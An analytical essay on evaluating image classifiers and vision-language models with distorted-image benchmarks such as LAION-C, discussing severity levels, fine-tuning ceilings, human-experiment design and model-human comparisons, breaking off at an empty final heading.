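At some levels the scores hardly separate the models. ViT-H gets 99.7% and 98.4% on the two mildest checkerboards, a ceiling effect that leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. Its scores on the two hardest mosaics, 14.3% and 14.7%, show a floor effect, because accuracy doesn't fall any further as the tiles grow from 16 to 28 pixels. This floor is above chance, but only slightly above the score of the hypothetical model that can only tell animals from objects. Averaging over all five levels dilutes real differences.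 Two models that are 30 points apart at one level and tied at the other four will be 6 points apart in the table.

Severity levels can also make a benchmark look better at separating models than it is. Li and colleagues tested nine models pre-trained on LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion images, and report a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C against about 10 on other benchmarks. But the four models with that pre-training in the main results have overall scores of 57.3%, 54.8%, 42.3% and 36.4%, a standard deviation of only 10 points. The 27-point figure almost certainly includes the spread between severity levels, which a designer can widen by adding very easy and nearly impossible levels.

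### Levels that don't track difficulty

In *VLM-RobustBench*, a higher severity level isn't always harder, and a mild version of one distortion can be harder than a severe version of another. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered the scores of nine vision-language models by 8.1 points on average. Reducing pictures to a tenth of their brightness lowered the scores by only 1.6 points. A very dark picture looks terrible to a person, but its pixel values still contain all the outlines, while frosted-glass blur displaces them.

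Models in the Qwen3-VL family lost fewer points as the frosted-glass level rose, from 7.0 at the low level to 5.6 at the middle and 4.1 at the high one. The distortion program may explain this. Frosted-glass programs usually swap neighbouring pixels and blur the result, and the published settings list only the width of the blur as changing between levels. If the swapping stays the same, a wider blur would smooth over the scrambled pixels, so the "high" level may not be a stronger distortion in practice.

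The frequency of such reversals is less certain. *VLM-RobustBench* counts one whenever a model's loss shrinks from one level to the next, which happened in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from university subjects. The paper attributes these reversals to real model behaviour because fixed random seeds make every run repeatable. But fixed seeds don't remove chance variation from which questions were sampled, and the samples had only 869 and 532 questions. The published rates at which answers change imply a standard error of about 0.9 points for a single loss at the low level on MMMU-Pro, while the average step from low to middle is about 0.5 points. Many of the MMMU-Pro reversals are therefore probably noise, although the frosted-glass result is far too large to be explained that way.

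An average loss also hides answers that improve. At the high level on MMBench, models got 6.3% of the questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly, and got 1.8% right that they had previously missed. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which stronger distortion moves some wrong answers towards the correct one but does more damage to correct answers, and interprets the improvements as instability. On LAION-C, a model that can't detect the object at all will still be right on about one image in 16, so a few correct answers at level 5 don't show that those images are still recognisable.

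Designers can set severity levels without testing them on a model. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of finding people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs, requires a measurable property of the image to rise or fall steadily across the three levels of each distortion. Eight of its nine distortions pass this check directly. The check applies to the average over a set of images, so the property can still change in the wrong direction in a single image. The property also isn't a measure of difficulty. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, average performance worsens with severity for all 23 distortions, but by very different amounts. Defocus in the distance raises the relative loss from 17.7% to 181.9%, while the loss changes much less for several other distortions. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) also warns that equal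 nominal levels can affect models differently.

Another approach is to find how much distortion makes a model fail on each picture, instead of using fixed levels. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* to produce examples of recognition lost through poor image quality. They applied increasing amounts of blur, noise, compression and downsampling, and checked after each step whether the model still recognised the subject, which meant accepting the right name and rejecting three wrong ones. They took the first failure as the limit for that picture and model.

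A benchmark that reported such limits would have fewer floors and ceilings, because the search could continue until the model failed. Stopping at the first failure is risky, though, because a model that passes each check 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten checks. Each limit would therefore need repeated checks. People are harder to test this way, since anyone who has seen the mild version of an image will recognise the severe one. They would have to start with the most distorted version and move to milder ones.

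### Can anything solve the images?

A benchmark full of unsolvable images would also produce low scores. To rule out this explanation, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on the six distortions and tested it on LAION-C again. They made over 336,000 distorted training images, spread evenly over the 16 superclasses, from photographs in ImageNet's training set, which doesn't overlap with the official validation set. The table gives accuracy in percent for the four distortions with consistent figures.

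| Distortion | All levels, before | All levels, after | Level 5, before | Level 5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 47.1 | 93.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 56.6 | 92.5 |

Accuracy on undistorted photographs barely moved, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

For the other two distortions, fine-tuning raises the scores in the summary table from 64.4% to 89.8% on Geometric Shapes and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. The paper's level-by-level scores conflict with these figures, mainly before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning they are closer, averaging about 90% and 61%. The level-by-level averages before fine-tuning resemble the scores of the two BEiT-v2 models, which do far better on stickers than on shapes. Perhaps two versions of these distortions existed and the team tested different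 models on different versions. The level-by-level figures for these two distortions are therefore unusable, but both tables show that fine-tuning helps.

### What a ceiling proves

Li and colleagues call the fine-tuned scores an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to reach. That's a sensible practical guess, because a normal model hasn't been trained on the distortions. But in their own results, the vision transformer trained with OpenAI's CLIP method scored 98.6% on the Luminance Checkerboard without this fine-tuning, higher than the fine-tuned ViT-H's 97.8%.

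Mathematically, the bound runs in the other direction. Let $A^*$ be the highest accuracy that any possible classifier could reach on these images. For every model $f$ that somebody actually trains,

$$\operatorname{Acc}(f)\le A^*$$

So a fine-tuned score is a lower bound on the accuracy that is possible, and a high score is much more informative than a low one. After fine-tuning, ViT-H scored 90.0% on the strongest Vertical Lines, so the strokes still contain enough information to name the category about nine times in ten. Its original 19.4% was therefore mostly a failure to use available information, which is what the benchmark is meant to detect. The 47.7% on the strongest mosaics is ambiguous, because the remaining images may be unsolvable or ViT-H may not have learned the distortion well enough. The team notes that more careful fine-tuning might raise the scores.

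Even a high score doesn't show that the object is still visible. During fine-tuning, a model can learn to use anything that predicts the label, including the background, and Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model relies on "spurious" features that people wouldn't use. To measure how much the background contributes, researchers could cover each object completely, apply the distortion, fine-tune a second copy of ViT-H on these pictures and test it on other photographs treated the same way. If that copy reached 40% on the strongest mosaics, most of the 47.7% could have come from the background.

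A high ceiling also doesn't show that people can solve the images. If a program rearranged the 50,176 pixels of every photograph in the same scrambled order, a person would see only coloured noise. No information would be lost, since anyone who knew the order could reverse it, and a network with enough training examples could learn to classify many of the results. LAION-C's distortions are much gentler, but the fine-tuned model had hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from, while the human participants had no practice on the six distortions before the test. If a fine-tuned model scores 90% at some severity level while people are at chance, that level can still test how models use information, but it doesn't belong in a benchmark meant to be solvable by people.

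## Measuring what people can do

People might score at chance on a severity level in one experiment and do well on it in another that gives them more time, fewer answers to choose from or help from other viewers. So any claim that people can solve an image has to come with a description of the experiment. The human scores for LAION-C, ImageNet-UA and ImageNet-A come from very different experiments.

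### LAION-C's laboratory test

Li and colleagues recruited 20 students through university mailing lists and checked that they had normal or corrected eyesight and no colour blindness. They dropped the data of one student who later reported extreme tiredness. Even if that student had scored ten points below the rest, including them would have lowered the average by only half a point. The other 19 each classified 600 distorted images, for a total of 11,400 trials.

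In each trial, a distorted image appeared in the centre of the screen for 2.5 seconds. A grid of 16 icons, one for each superclass, then appeared for 2 seconds, and the participant clicked on one. Participants who hadn't answered with 0.75 seconds left saw a message urging them to choose. The trials were split into ten blocks of 60, and participants could rest as long as they liked between blocks, so the main test took at least 45 minutes.

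Participants sat in a dark cabin with their chin on a rest, 65 centimetres from the screen. The darkness prevented reflections, which could have interfered with a distortion like the Luminance Checkerboard. The chin rest kept the picture, about 5.7 centimetres across, the same apparent size for everyone. It also stopped participants from moving back to make sense of a puzzling picture, as someone might hold a phone at arm's length until the tiles of a mosaic blend together.

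The viewing time of 2.5 seconds was a compromise between giving people time to think and keeping the session short. Doubling it would have added 25 minutes. The short answer window also saves time, but it disadvantages hesitant people, and Li and colleagues don't say how they scored trials without an answer. If participants didn't answer 5% of the trials and these counted as errors, a true accuracy of 50% would be measured as 47.5%.

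Icons are quicker to find than words. Participants also saw examples of what each category includes, since some categories are broader than in everyday use. Before the main test, they practised on 45 clean images and 45 images with distortions that weren't in the test, so they learned the layout without getting used to the test's mosaics or stickers. Their accuracy on the clean images would show how much the time limits and the clicking lowered their scores, but the published results don't include it.

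The practice rule keeps the distortions unfamiliar only until the test begins. Each participant then saw 300 images with the same distortion, split into five blocks, and the published scores combine all five. Comparing scores from the first and fifth blocks would show whether people improved during the test.

Finally, participants earned an extra $0.50 for every block in which they passed a 90% accuracy threshold. Bonuses help keep people trying in a long, monotonous task, but this one looks almost impossible to win. The blocks mixed all five severity levels, and even on Glitched, the distortion people handled best, the top scorer averaged 78.7%. Someone with that accuracy would get more than 90% right in fewer than one block in a hundred. Yet Li and colleagues write that bonuses helped lift the final pay above the local minimum wage. They calibrated the threshold on their own baseline data,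 so perhaps it was 90% of a baseline score. If it was 90% correct, most participants would soon have noticed that the bonus was out of reach, and some may have put in less effort.

### What an average of 47.0% covers

The table gives human accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Distortion | Average observer | Best observer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 7.2 |
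| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 11.7 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 7.7 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 10.3 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 6.1 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 6.6 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 8.2 |

The 47.0% average combines easy images from the low severity levels with nearly hopeless ones from the high levels, so it doesn't mean that people find every image moderately hard.

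The averages limit how much of the benchmark could be solvable. Suppose a level is solvable if people get at least 75% of its images right, and suppose they never do worse than chance (6.25%) at the other levels. Stickers can then have at most one solvable level, because two levels at 75% and three at chance would average 33.8%, which is above its actual average. By the same arithmetic, Geometric Shapes and Vertical Lines can have at most two solvable levels each, Mosaic and the checkerboard three each, and Glitched four. At most 15 of the 30 combinations of distortion and level could therefore be solvable. The real number is probably lower, since accuracy usually declines gradually instead of dropping straight from 75% to chance.

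No two participants saw the same image, so each tested image has exactly one human answer. The 11,400 tested images are only 8.7% of the benchmark, or about 380 for each combination of distortion and level. This is enough to estimate average accuracy, but not to judge whether people can recognise a particular image. If people score 50% at some level, everybody might recognise half the images and nobody the rest, or every image might have a 50% chance of being recognised. Only the first case would leave a clear set of solvable images to keep, and one answer per image isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

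### The best human observer is several people

The 55.2% reported for the "best human observer" is the mean of the six best scores in the table. Each participant apparently saw only two distortions, with 300 images each, so nobody took the whole test. The figure therefore combines scores from at least three people, and possibly six.

The following calculations use the published design and don't appear in the paper. Each of the 19 people saw two distortions, so about six people saw each distortion. One person's score on 300 images has a standard error of about 2.9 points when accuracy is near 50%, by the same formula used for the models.

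Even if six people are equally able, one of them will come out on top by luck. The highest of six independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above their mean, so the best score would be too high by

$$1.27\times 2.9\approx 3.7\text{ points}$$

The actual gap between best and average is 8.2 points, so the participants probably differed in ability. A gap of that size suggests that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Luck would then account for about a fifth of both the variance between people and the gap. If the six winners took the test again with new images, they should score about 1.6 points lower, or between 53% and 54%. This estimate is rough because it infers the whole spread from the top scores alone.

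The expected best score also rises with the number of participants, even if human vision is no different. With the same spread and 20 people per distortion, it would be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 59%. The expected average doesn't rise in this way. Its standard error is between 1.1 and 1.5 points, depending on how strongly people's scores on different distortions are correlated, so the average for students like these is probably within three points of 47%.

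Recent reporting guidance supports using the average. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, a report should give the number of human participants, their performance statistics and any important differences between the human test and the model's. It must also briefly justify summarizing human performance with anything other than the mean or the measure it uses for the model. LAION-C meets most of these requirements, because Li and colleagues publish the average, the number of participants and a detailed protocol, but a comparison based on the "best human observer" would need a justification.

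*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* points out that researchers have examined AI systems' performance very critically but have rarely asked how a study selected and scored its human participants. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends practices from psychology, such as testing the images in a pilot study, recruiting many participants and giving people and models the same trials.

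### Two looser standards

The human scores for the other two benchmarks are much higher. Part of the reason is that they measure something else.

| | LAION-C | ImageNet-UA | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 students | paid online raters | graduate students |
| Preparation | 90 practice images | written instructions; could search the web for pictures of a class | memorised the classes |
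| Time per image | 2.5 s to look, 2 s to answer | about 4 s on average | unspecified |
| Possible answers | 16 categories | labels from 100 or 200 classes, or "too corrupted" | 200 classes |
| Counts as correct | one person's answer | majority of four | unspecified |
| Score | 47.0% | 91.2% | about 90% |

For ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to confirm that their optimised distortions at medium strength leave the object recognisable. They paid raters $0.05 per label, which came to about $45 an hour. Four people labelled each image, and the majority decided. The raters got 95.4% of the clean images right and 91.2% of the distorted ones. (The eight scores behind the second figure actually average 90.8%. The number of classes is also uncertain, since the paper gives both 100 and 200.)

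Raters correctly identified between 90% and 93.4% of the images for most distortions, including elastic warping and JPEG compression, but only 80.2% for Glitch. They marked another 16.0% of the Glitch images as corrupted or ambiguous and got the remaining 3.8% wrong, so they usually knew when they couldn't identify a Glitch image. LAION-C doesn't let participants mark images this way, so those who can't see anything have to guess.

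Raters also marked 4.2% of the clean images as corrupted or ambiguous, probably because of bad labels or unclear pictures. Without the clean images for comparison, these problems would also have been attributed to the distortions.

Kaufmann and colleagues don't say what happens when only two of the four raters agree, and this affects how the majority vote changes the score. Suppose every rater has the same independent chance of being right on every image. If three raters must be correct, each must be right about 87% of the time to produce a score of 91.2%. If two matching answers are enough, because wrong answers are spread over many labels, each needs to be right only about 70% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote would change LAION-C's 47.0% to 27% with the strict rule and 64% with the lenient one. Real images differ in difficulty, which shrinks these effects, but a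 group's score is still not a measure of individual accuracy.

The human accuracy figure for ImageNet-A is much less well supported. Hendrycks and colleagues give it one sentence, estimating their graduate students' accuracy at about 90%. Graduate students also selected the images, which partly explains the high score.

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows that an apparent difference between people and machines can depend heavily on which of them is used to select the images. Earlier researchers had cropped and shrunk photographs step by step until most people no longer recognised the object. At the last step, the share of people who got it right fell by 0.71, while the accuracy of vision algorithms on the same crops fell by only 0.14. When Funke and colleagues used a neural network to choose the crops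 in a similar way, the network's confidence in the right answer also fell sharply, by 0.99, but on different crops.

"Solvable by humans" means something different for each benchmark. For ImageNet-A, people who know the classes well can identify images that people like them selected. For ImageNet-UA, a small group of careful raters can usually agree on the right label. For LAION-C, a single student, after a short look, picks the right category out of 16 a little under half the time. The first two results can't show that people would do well on LAION-C, though its images may be solvable despite the low score.

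### Should people have a time limit?

Psychologists have a useful distinction for this question. As Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains it, competence is what a system knows and performance is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip. Limited time, poor eyesight or an awkward way of answering can likewise keep people or machines from showing what they can do. (*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.)

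An image is solvable if people can identify what it shows, however long they take, so a time limit can only interfere with measuring solvability. If someone needs ten seconds to find the dog, the image still contained enough information to identify it.

The size of the effect depends on the image. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues showed 24 people computer-generated objects, some upright and some rotated into odd positions. With unlimited viewing time, people chose the right one of two names for 98.9% of the rotated objects. When the image appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell much further on rotated objects than on upright ones, and their accuracy on rotated objects approached that of the vision networks in the study. Everyone did the brief version first, so they had already glimpsed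 each image before they saw it without a time limit. Ollikka and colleagues think this made no real difference because the unlimited version was so easy.

Those limits are far stricter than LAION-C's. Without a limit, people took 2.0 seconds on average to look at an image of a complete, undistorted object and answer, so 2.5 seconds would probably have been enough for most of them on such images. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) reports that people can need seconds to recognise minimal images, which are crops that become unrecognisable if cut any smaller, but recognise full objects equally well after 50 milliseconds. The extra time probably goes into working out what the small parts of the object are. The paper also cites experiments in which people took longer to recognise partly covered objects. LAION-C's stickers and shapes cover objects, and its mosaics reduce them to a few blocks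 of colour, so some participants may well have run out of time, though nobody has tested how many.

There are still good reasons to limit how long people see each image. Firestone suggests that a fair comparison can place machine-like limits on people. Many vision networks process an image in a single pass, which resembles the first fast stage of human vision more than the slower reasoning that follows. A brief exposure keeps most of that reasoning out of the human score. Funke and colleagues add that such a network has no real equivalent of viewing time, so human accuracy has to be interpreted together with the exposure time. Earlier experiments with 16 categories showed images for 200 milliseconds. LAION-C's participants had 2.5 seconds, long enough to look around the image and reason about it, so their score doesn't isolate fast vision.

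A second reason is that viewing time can measure difficulty. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), 2,647 people online saw ordinary photographs for one of six durations, from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds, and then chose from 50 names without time pressure. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration. A photograph's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of them got it right. The researchers collected about 200,000 answers for 4,771 photographs and found that nearly 90% of the images in two popular test sets were easy by this measure.

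This method would suit distorted images. People can solve both a sticker image they recognise in a tenth of a second and one that takes them ten seconds, but a model's failure on the first is more surprising. The durations would have to change, because Mayo and colleagues tested nothing between 250 milliseconds and 10 seconds, and the time people need to recognise many distorted images is probably in that range.

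They also repeated the test in a laboratory with 12 people and 200 of the photographs. With 10 seconds of viewing, these people were nearly 100% accurate, about ten percentage points better than the online group, probably because they were less distracted. At 17 milliseconds they did only half as well as the online group, whose slower monitors seem to have shown the images for about twice as long as intended. An online study can therefore understate what people can do with long viewing times and overstate what they can do with very short ones.

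### Should people choose from a list?

A fixed list of labels makes scoring simple, because nobody has to decide whether a typed answer of "wolf" counts as "dog". The list also gives people the same task as an image classifier, which can answer only with the labels it was trained on.

But a list lets people pick the right label for something they don't recognise. Firestone describes an experiment he and Zhou ran with patterns that look meaningless to people but that networks confidently label as familiar objects. One consists of grey, black and white bars, which a network labels a crossword puzzle. Hardly anybody would say that if asked an open question. When people had to choose from a few labels, they chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. They probably chose "crossword puzzle" because it was the best label available, not because they believed they were looking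 at one.

The number of labels changes the score as well. In a simple model, people recognise a share $k$ of the images and guess evenly among $m$ answers on the rest, so their accuracy is

$$a = k+\frac{1-k}{m}$$

If people either recognize an image or guess at random, LAION-C's 47.0% with 16 answers means they recognize $k=43.5\%$ of the images. The same people would score 72% with two labels and 45% with 50. Ollikka's 98.9% comes from a two-label test, so comparing it directly with 47.0% exaggerates the difference between the two sets of images. Real guesses are also better than random, because someone who makes out four legs can rule out the boat.

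Experimenters could learn more by asking participants, after each choice, whether they had recognised the object or guessed. Participants could also name their second choice, as Firestone suggests, since benchmarks often credit a model when the right label is among its top few answers. If most people's second choice is correct, the image contains more usable information than their first choices suggest.

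### A specification of human solvability

A benchmark that claims its images are solvable by humans could define and test the claim like this:

1. The participants are adults with normal or corrected eyesight who have not practised on the distortions. Each of them sees each photograph only once, in one version.
2. They look for as long as they like, pick one answer from the same list that the models get, and then say whether they recognised the object or guessed.
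3. Ten people see each distorted image. It counts as solvable if at least eight of them choose the right answer.
4. Ten other people see the undistorted photograph. If fewer than eight of them are right, the label or the photograph is at fault, and the organiser removes all its versions.
5. For each distortion and severity level, the organiser publishes the share of solvable images and the number of correct answers for every image.

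The third rule's threshold of at least eight correct answers out of ten is a judgment call, but a reasonable one. An image that 90% of people can identify has a 93% chance of passing, compared with 5% for an image that only half can identify. With 16 categories, random guessing would almost never pass.

Researchers who publish the counts don't have to delete the difficult images. Mayo and colleagues warn that datasets built on quick agreement between annotators tend to lose these images. Publishing the counts also lets other researchers set a lower threshold, or look only at images that people say they recognised. But anyone who keeps only the images that passed needs new participants to measure human accuracy on them, because some will have passed by luck.

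The whole test is feasible for a benchmark of LAION-C's size if it uses a sample. The sample could be 600 photographs, each in six versions, one clean and five with different combinations of distortion and level. That gives 100 images for each of the 30 combinations. Sixty people would each see every photograph once, in mixed order, with ten people seeing each version. This takes 36,000 trials, about three times as many as LAION-C's experiment, and the share of solvable images for each combination would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

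Mayo and colleagues' laboratory participants needed almost an hour for 200 images and were paid $20. At that rate, each person would need about three sessions, and all 180 sessions would cost around $3,600 in participant payments. A second group could take the same test with a 2.5-second limit, which would show how many of the human errors on LAION-C are due to time pressure.

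## Comparing models with people

On LAION-C, people and models choose from the same 16 categories but under different conditions, some of which affect the scores.

### How a model's answer becomes a score

Li and colleagues determine an image classifier's answer from its average probability for each superclass. A classifier never runs out of time, and it has trained on more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs.

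GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received written instructions instead. The prompt asked for the main object in exactly one word, described each category with a few examples ("trout, shark, whale" for fish) and told the model to guess if it was unsure. The human task was similar, since participants also saw examples and had to pick a category. The one-word rule keeps a model from writing out its reasoning first. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, so anyone repeating the test must decide how much reasoning to allow, much as Li and colleagues had to decide how long people could look at the images.

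Models also process images at different sizes. A LAION-C image is 224 pixels wide, and some vision transformers enlarge it before cutting it into patches. Enlarging adds no information, but each patch then covers a smaller piece of the original image. The table lists six transformers by the width of that piece.

| Model | Input width (pixels) | Number of patches | Patch width in original pixels | LAION-C accuracy (%) |
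|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 560 | 1,600 | 5.6 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 448 | 1,024 | 7.0 | 66.8 |
| ViT-H | 336 | 576 | 9.3 | 57.3 |
| ViT-L (OpenAI's CLIP) | 224 | 256 | 14.0 | 57.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 196 | 16.0 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 384 | 144 | 18.7 | 36.4 |

Accuracy falls almost steadily as the patches get coarser. The models also differ in size and training, so the drop can't be attributed to patch width alone. But ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are about the same size, and ViT-B/16 scores 10.7 points higher even though it learned from about 14 million images, compared with about two billion web images for ViT-B/32. Patch width is therefore a serious alternative to training data as an explanation for the differences in accuracy.

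Vision-language models resize pictures, so they may not work with a picture at the size the tester sent. According to *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026), their visual encoders typically work at 224 or 336 pixels per side, and some cut larger pictures into tiles.

### Results by distortion

The table compares the best model with the best human on each distortion. Its last column shows how far EVA-G, the best model overall, is ahead of the average participant. Accuracies are in percent and differences in percentage points.

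| Distortion | Best model | Best human | Model minus human | EVA-G minus average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 (EVA02-L) | 58.0 | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Glitched | 78.2 (EVA02-L) | 78.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2 (EVA02-L) | 55.3 | +2.9 | +10.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6 (ViT-L) | 63.4 | +35.2 | +44.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0 (EVA-G) | 40.4 | +40.6 | +46.7 |
| Stickers | 53.4 (EVA-G) | 35.7 | +17.7 | +24.3 |

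Models beat people on LAION-C, but the size of their lead depends heavily on which distortions the designers chose. EVA-G leads the average participant by 20.5 points overall, but by an average of only 2.6 points on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, compared with 38.4 on the other three distortions. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best models and the best people score about the same. One person's score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so none of the gaps on those three distortions is large enough to show which is ahead.

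GPT-4o scored 54.1% overall and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both slightly above the average person. Each model did better than the average person on some distortions and worse on others. GPT-4o was 27 points ahead on the checkerboard but 8 points behind on Mosaic. Gemini was behind on all three distortions in the upper half of the table, by almost 25 points on Glitched.

Seven of the 16 image classifiers beat the human average of 47.0%. ResNet-50 scores 19.9% and trails the average person on every distortion, by 13 to 50 points. Its score on Stickers, 7.0%, is close to chance.

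### From people ahead to models ahead

A few years earlier, researchers would have expected ResNet-50's result. LAION-C's human experiment follows a 2018 design by Geirhos and colleagues. Li and colleagues recount that people vastly outperformed the best networks on distorted images at that time. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, published by Geirhos and colleagues in 2021, reported a larger comparison covering 52 models and 17 kinds of altered images. By then the gap had narrowed, and the models trained on the most data also made the most human-like mistakes.

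On the same LAION-C images, people outperform some models, as in earlier comparisons, but not the best ones. The best models did better even though participants had 2.5 seconds to look, compared with 200 milliseconds in earlier experiments.

These scores are for models from 2024 or earlier, and published LAION-C results for newer models are hard to find. *Back to Source* used the LAION-C distortions in 2026 to test adaptation methods, but this doesn't show how well the latest models perform without adaptation.

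*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) is the nearest recent equivalent, though it has no distortion program. It tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 80 filled black silhouettes, with 16 categories to choose from. Ten people had averaged 71.9% on these silhouettes in an earlier study, and 34 of the 45 models did better. A silhouette has no texture, colour or background, so these models can recognise many objects from their outlines alone.

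### Where people still lead

People keep a clear lead on some visual tests, but naming a single damaged object is becoming a poor place to look for it.

For *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) removed the background from pictures of everyday objects, replaced the objects' contours with dots or short line segments, and then left out more and more of these fragments. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 12 categories. They saw the sparsest outlines first, so that the fuller ones couldn't give the answers away. With 35% of the fragments left, people got about half the objects right. Most of the more than 1,000 vision models tested did little better than chance.

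The team also trained a simple classifier on each model's features, using 120 new fragmented pictures, to help the models. This raised their scores, but not to the human level. On the fitted curves, people score about 83% and the models with classifiers about 44% when all the fragments are present. With 12% of the fragments, the two score roughly the same.

People recognized broken outlines better than ordinary vision models did, but GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, without any extra training did almost as well as people. Across the other models, accuracy correlated strongly with the size of the training set (0.81).

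Tests that require a viewer to search a scene have remained much harder for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents ActiveVision, a benchmark of 85 questions in 17 tasks, such as counting the shapes that appear only once. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 answered nine questions correctly (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 answered three (3.5%), both at their highest effort settings. GPT-5.5 answered two correctly without seeing the images. These results date from July 2026, and there are stronger models now, but even GPT-6-Astra did poorly at counting on HumanSightBench.

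People's lead over models is smaller on visual illusions and odd-looking scenes. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) reports 93.3% for people and about 69% for the best model, compared with 29% for guessing. However, a text-only version of GPT-4 Turbo answered 88% of the questions about motion illusions correctly, so a high model score in that category is weak evidence of visual ability.

### Does shrinking the picture remove the gap?

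Some apparent failures of recognition come from processing the picture at the wrong scale. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) introduced HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated scenes, each with a word or an object hidden in its large-scale pattern. For example, a city park might form the shape of a cat. When 11 vision-language models were asked what was in the full-size pictures, none identified more than 5.4% of either the words or the objects. Hints and worked examples barely helped.

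When the pictures were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model scored at least 91% on both. Shrinking blurs the details of the park until mainly the cat is left. Changing the brightness or contrast almost never helped.

Li, Cai and Wang say that people resolve such pictures instinctively, but they describe this rather than measure it. They recommend that human viewers step back or squint. Someone whose head is held still by a chin rest, as in the LAION-C experiment, could not step back and might miss some of the hidden figures too.

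Shrinking the image doesn't help every model. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) repeated the test on a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B. Its accuracy fell from 17.0% at full size to 2.7% when the longer side was 64 pixels, probably because too little detail remained for this model to use.

Chen and Soydaner then showed the same model seven versions of each picture, including blurred, high-contrast and edges-only ones. Accuracy rose from 17.0% to 98.2%, but a picture counted as solved if any version produced a correct answer. Seven independent tries, each with a 17% chance of success, would produce at least one correct answer 73% of the time. The filters clearly help, but they account for only part of the increase.

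Trained models do about as well as people on the hidden-figure tests that have human scores. Chen and Soydaner used similar filters and a CLIP model, which scored 97.6% on hidden animals, compared with 93.0% for people. On hidden digits, the model scored 96.0% and people 96.7%. Because the model was fine-tuned on this kind of picture, the comparison is more like LAION-C's fine-tuning ceiling than a test of unfamiliar images.

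Image resizing doesn't explain every failure. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* compares grids of text characters with grids of filled squares. Claude and ChatGPT read at least 83% of the text grids' contents correctly but did much worse with the squares, even though both kinds of image were resized the same way.

On LAION-C, shrinking the image might help with Mosaic. At level 3, reducing the image to 28 by 28 pixels would turn each tile into a single pixel of its average colour, removing the misleading pictures inside the tiles. Shrinking can't do much for Stickers, because it doesn't restore what the stickers cover.

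### Do models and people fail on the same images?

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on completely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure this. It uses Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement $p_e$ is the share expected by chance for two independent observers with the same accuracies. A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

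Suppose a person gets 50 of 100 images right, a model gets 70 right, and their answers divide like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 40 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 30 | 20 |

They agree on 40 + 20 = 60 images, so $p_o=0.6$. By chance they would both be right on 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the images and both wrong on 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, so $p_e=0.5$. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{0.6-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.2$$

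A kappa of 1 is impossible here because the model gets 20 more images right than the person does. Even if the model solved every image the person solved, they would disagree on 20 others, so the highest possible agreement is 0.8. The highest possible kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa by supposing that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the person's accuracy is 50%, kappa equals the share of copied results, whatever the model's accuracy. In the example, that share is 20%. At other human accuracies, kappa also depends on the difference between the person's accuracy and the model's.

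### What LAION-C's low values mean

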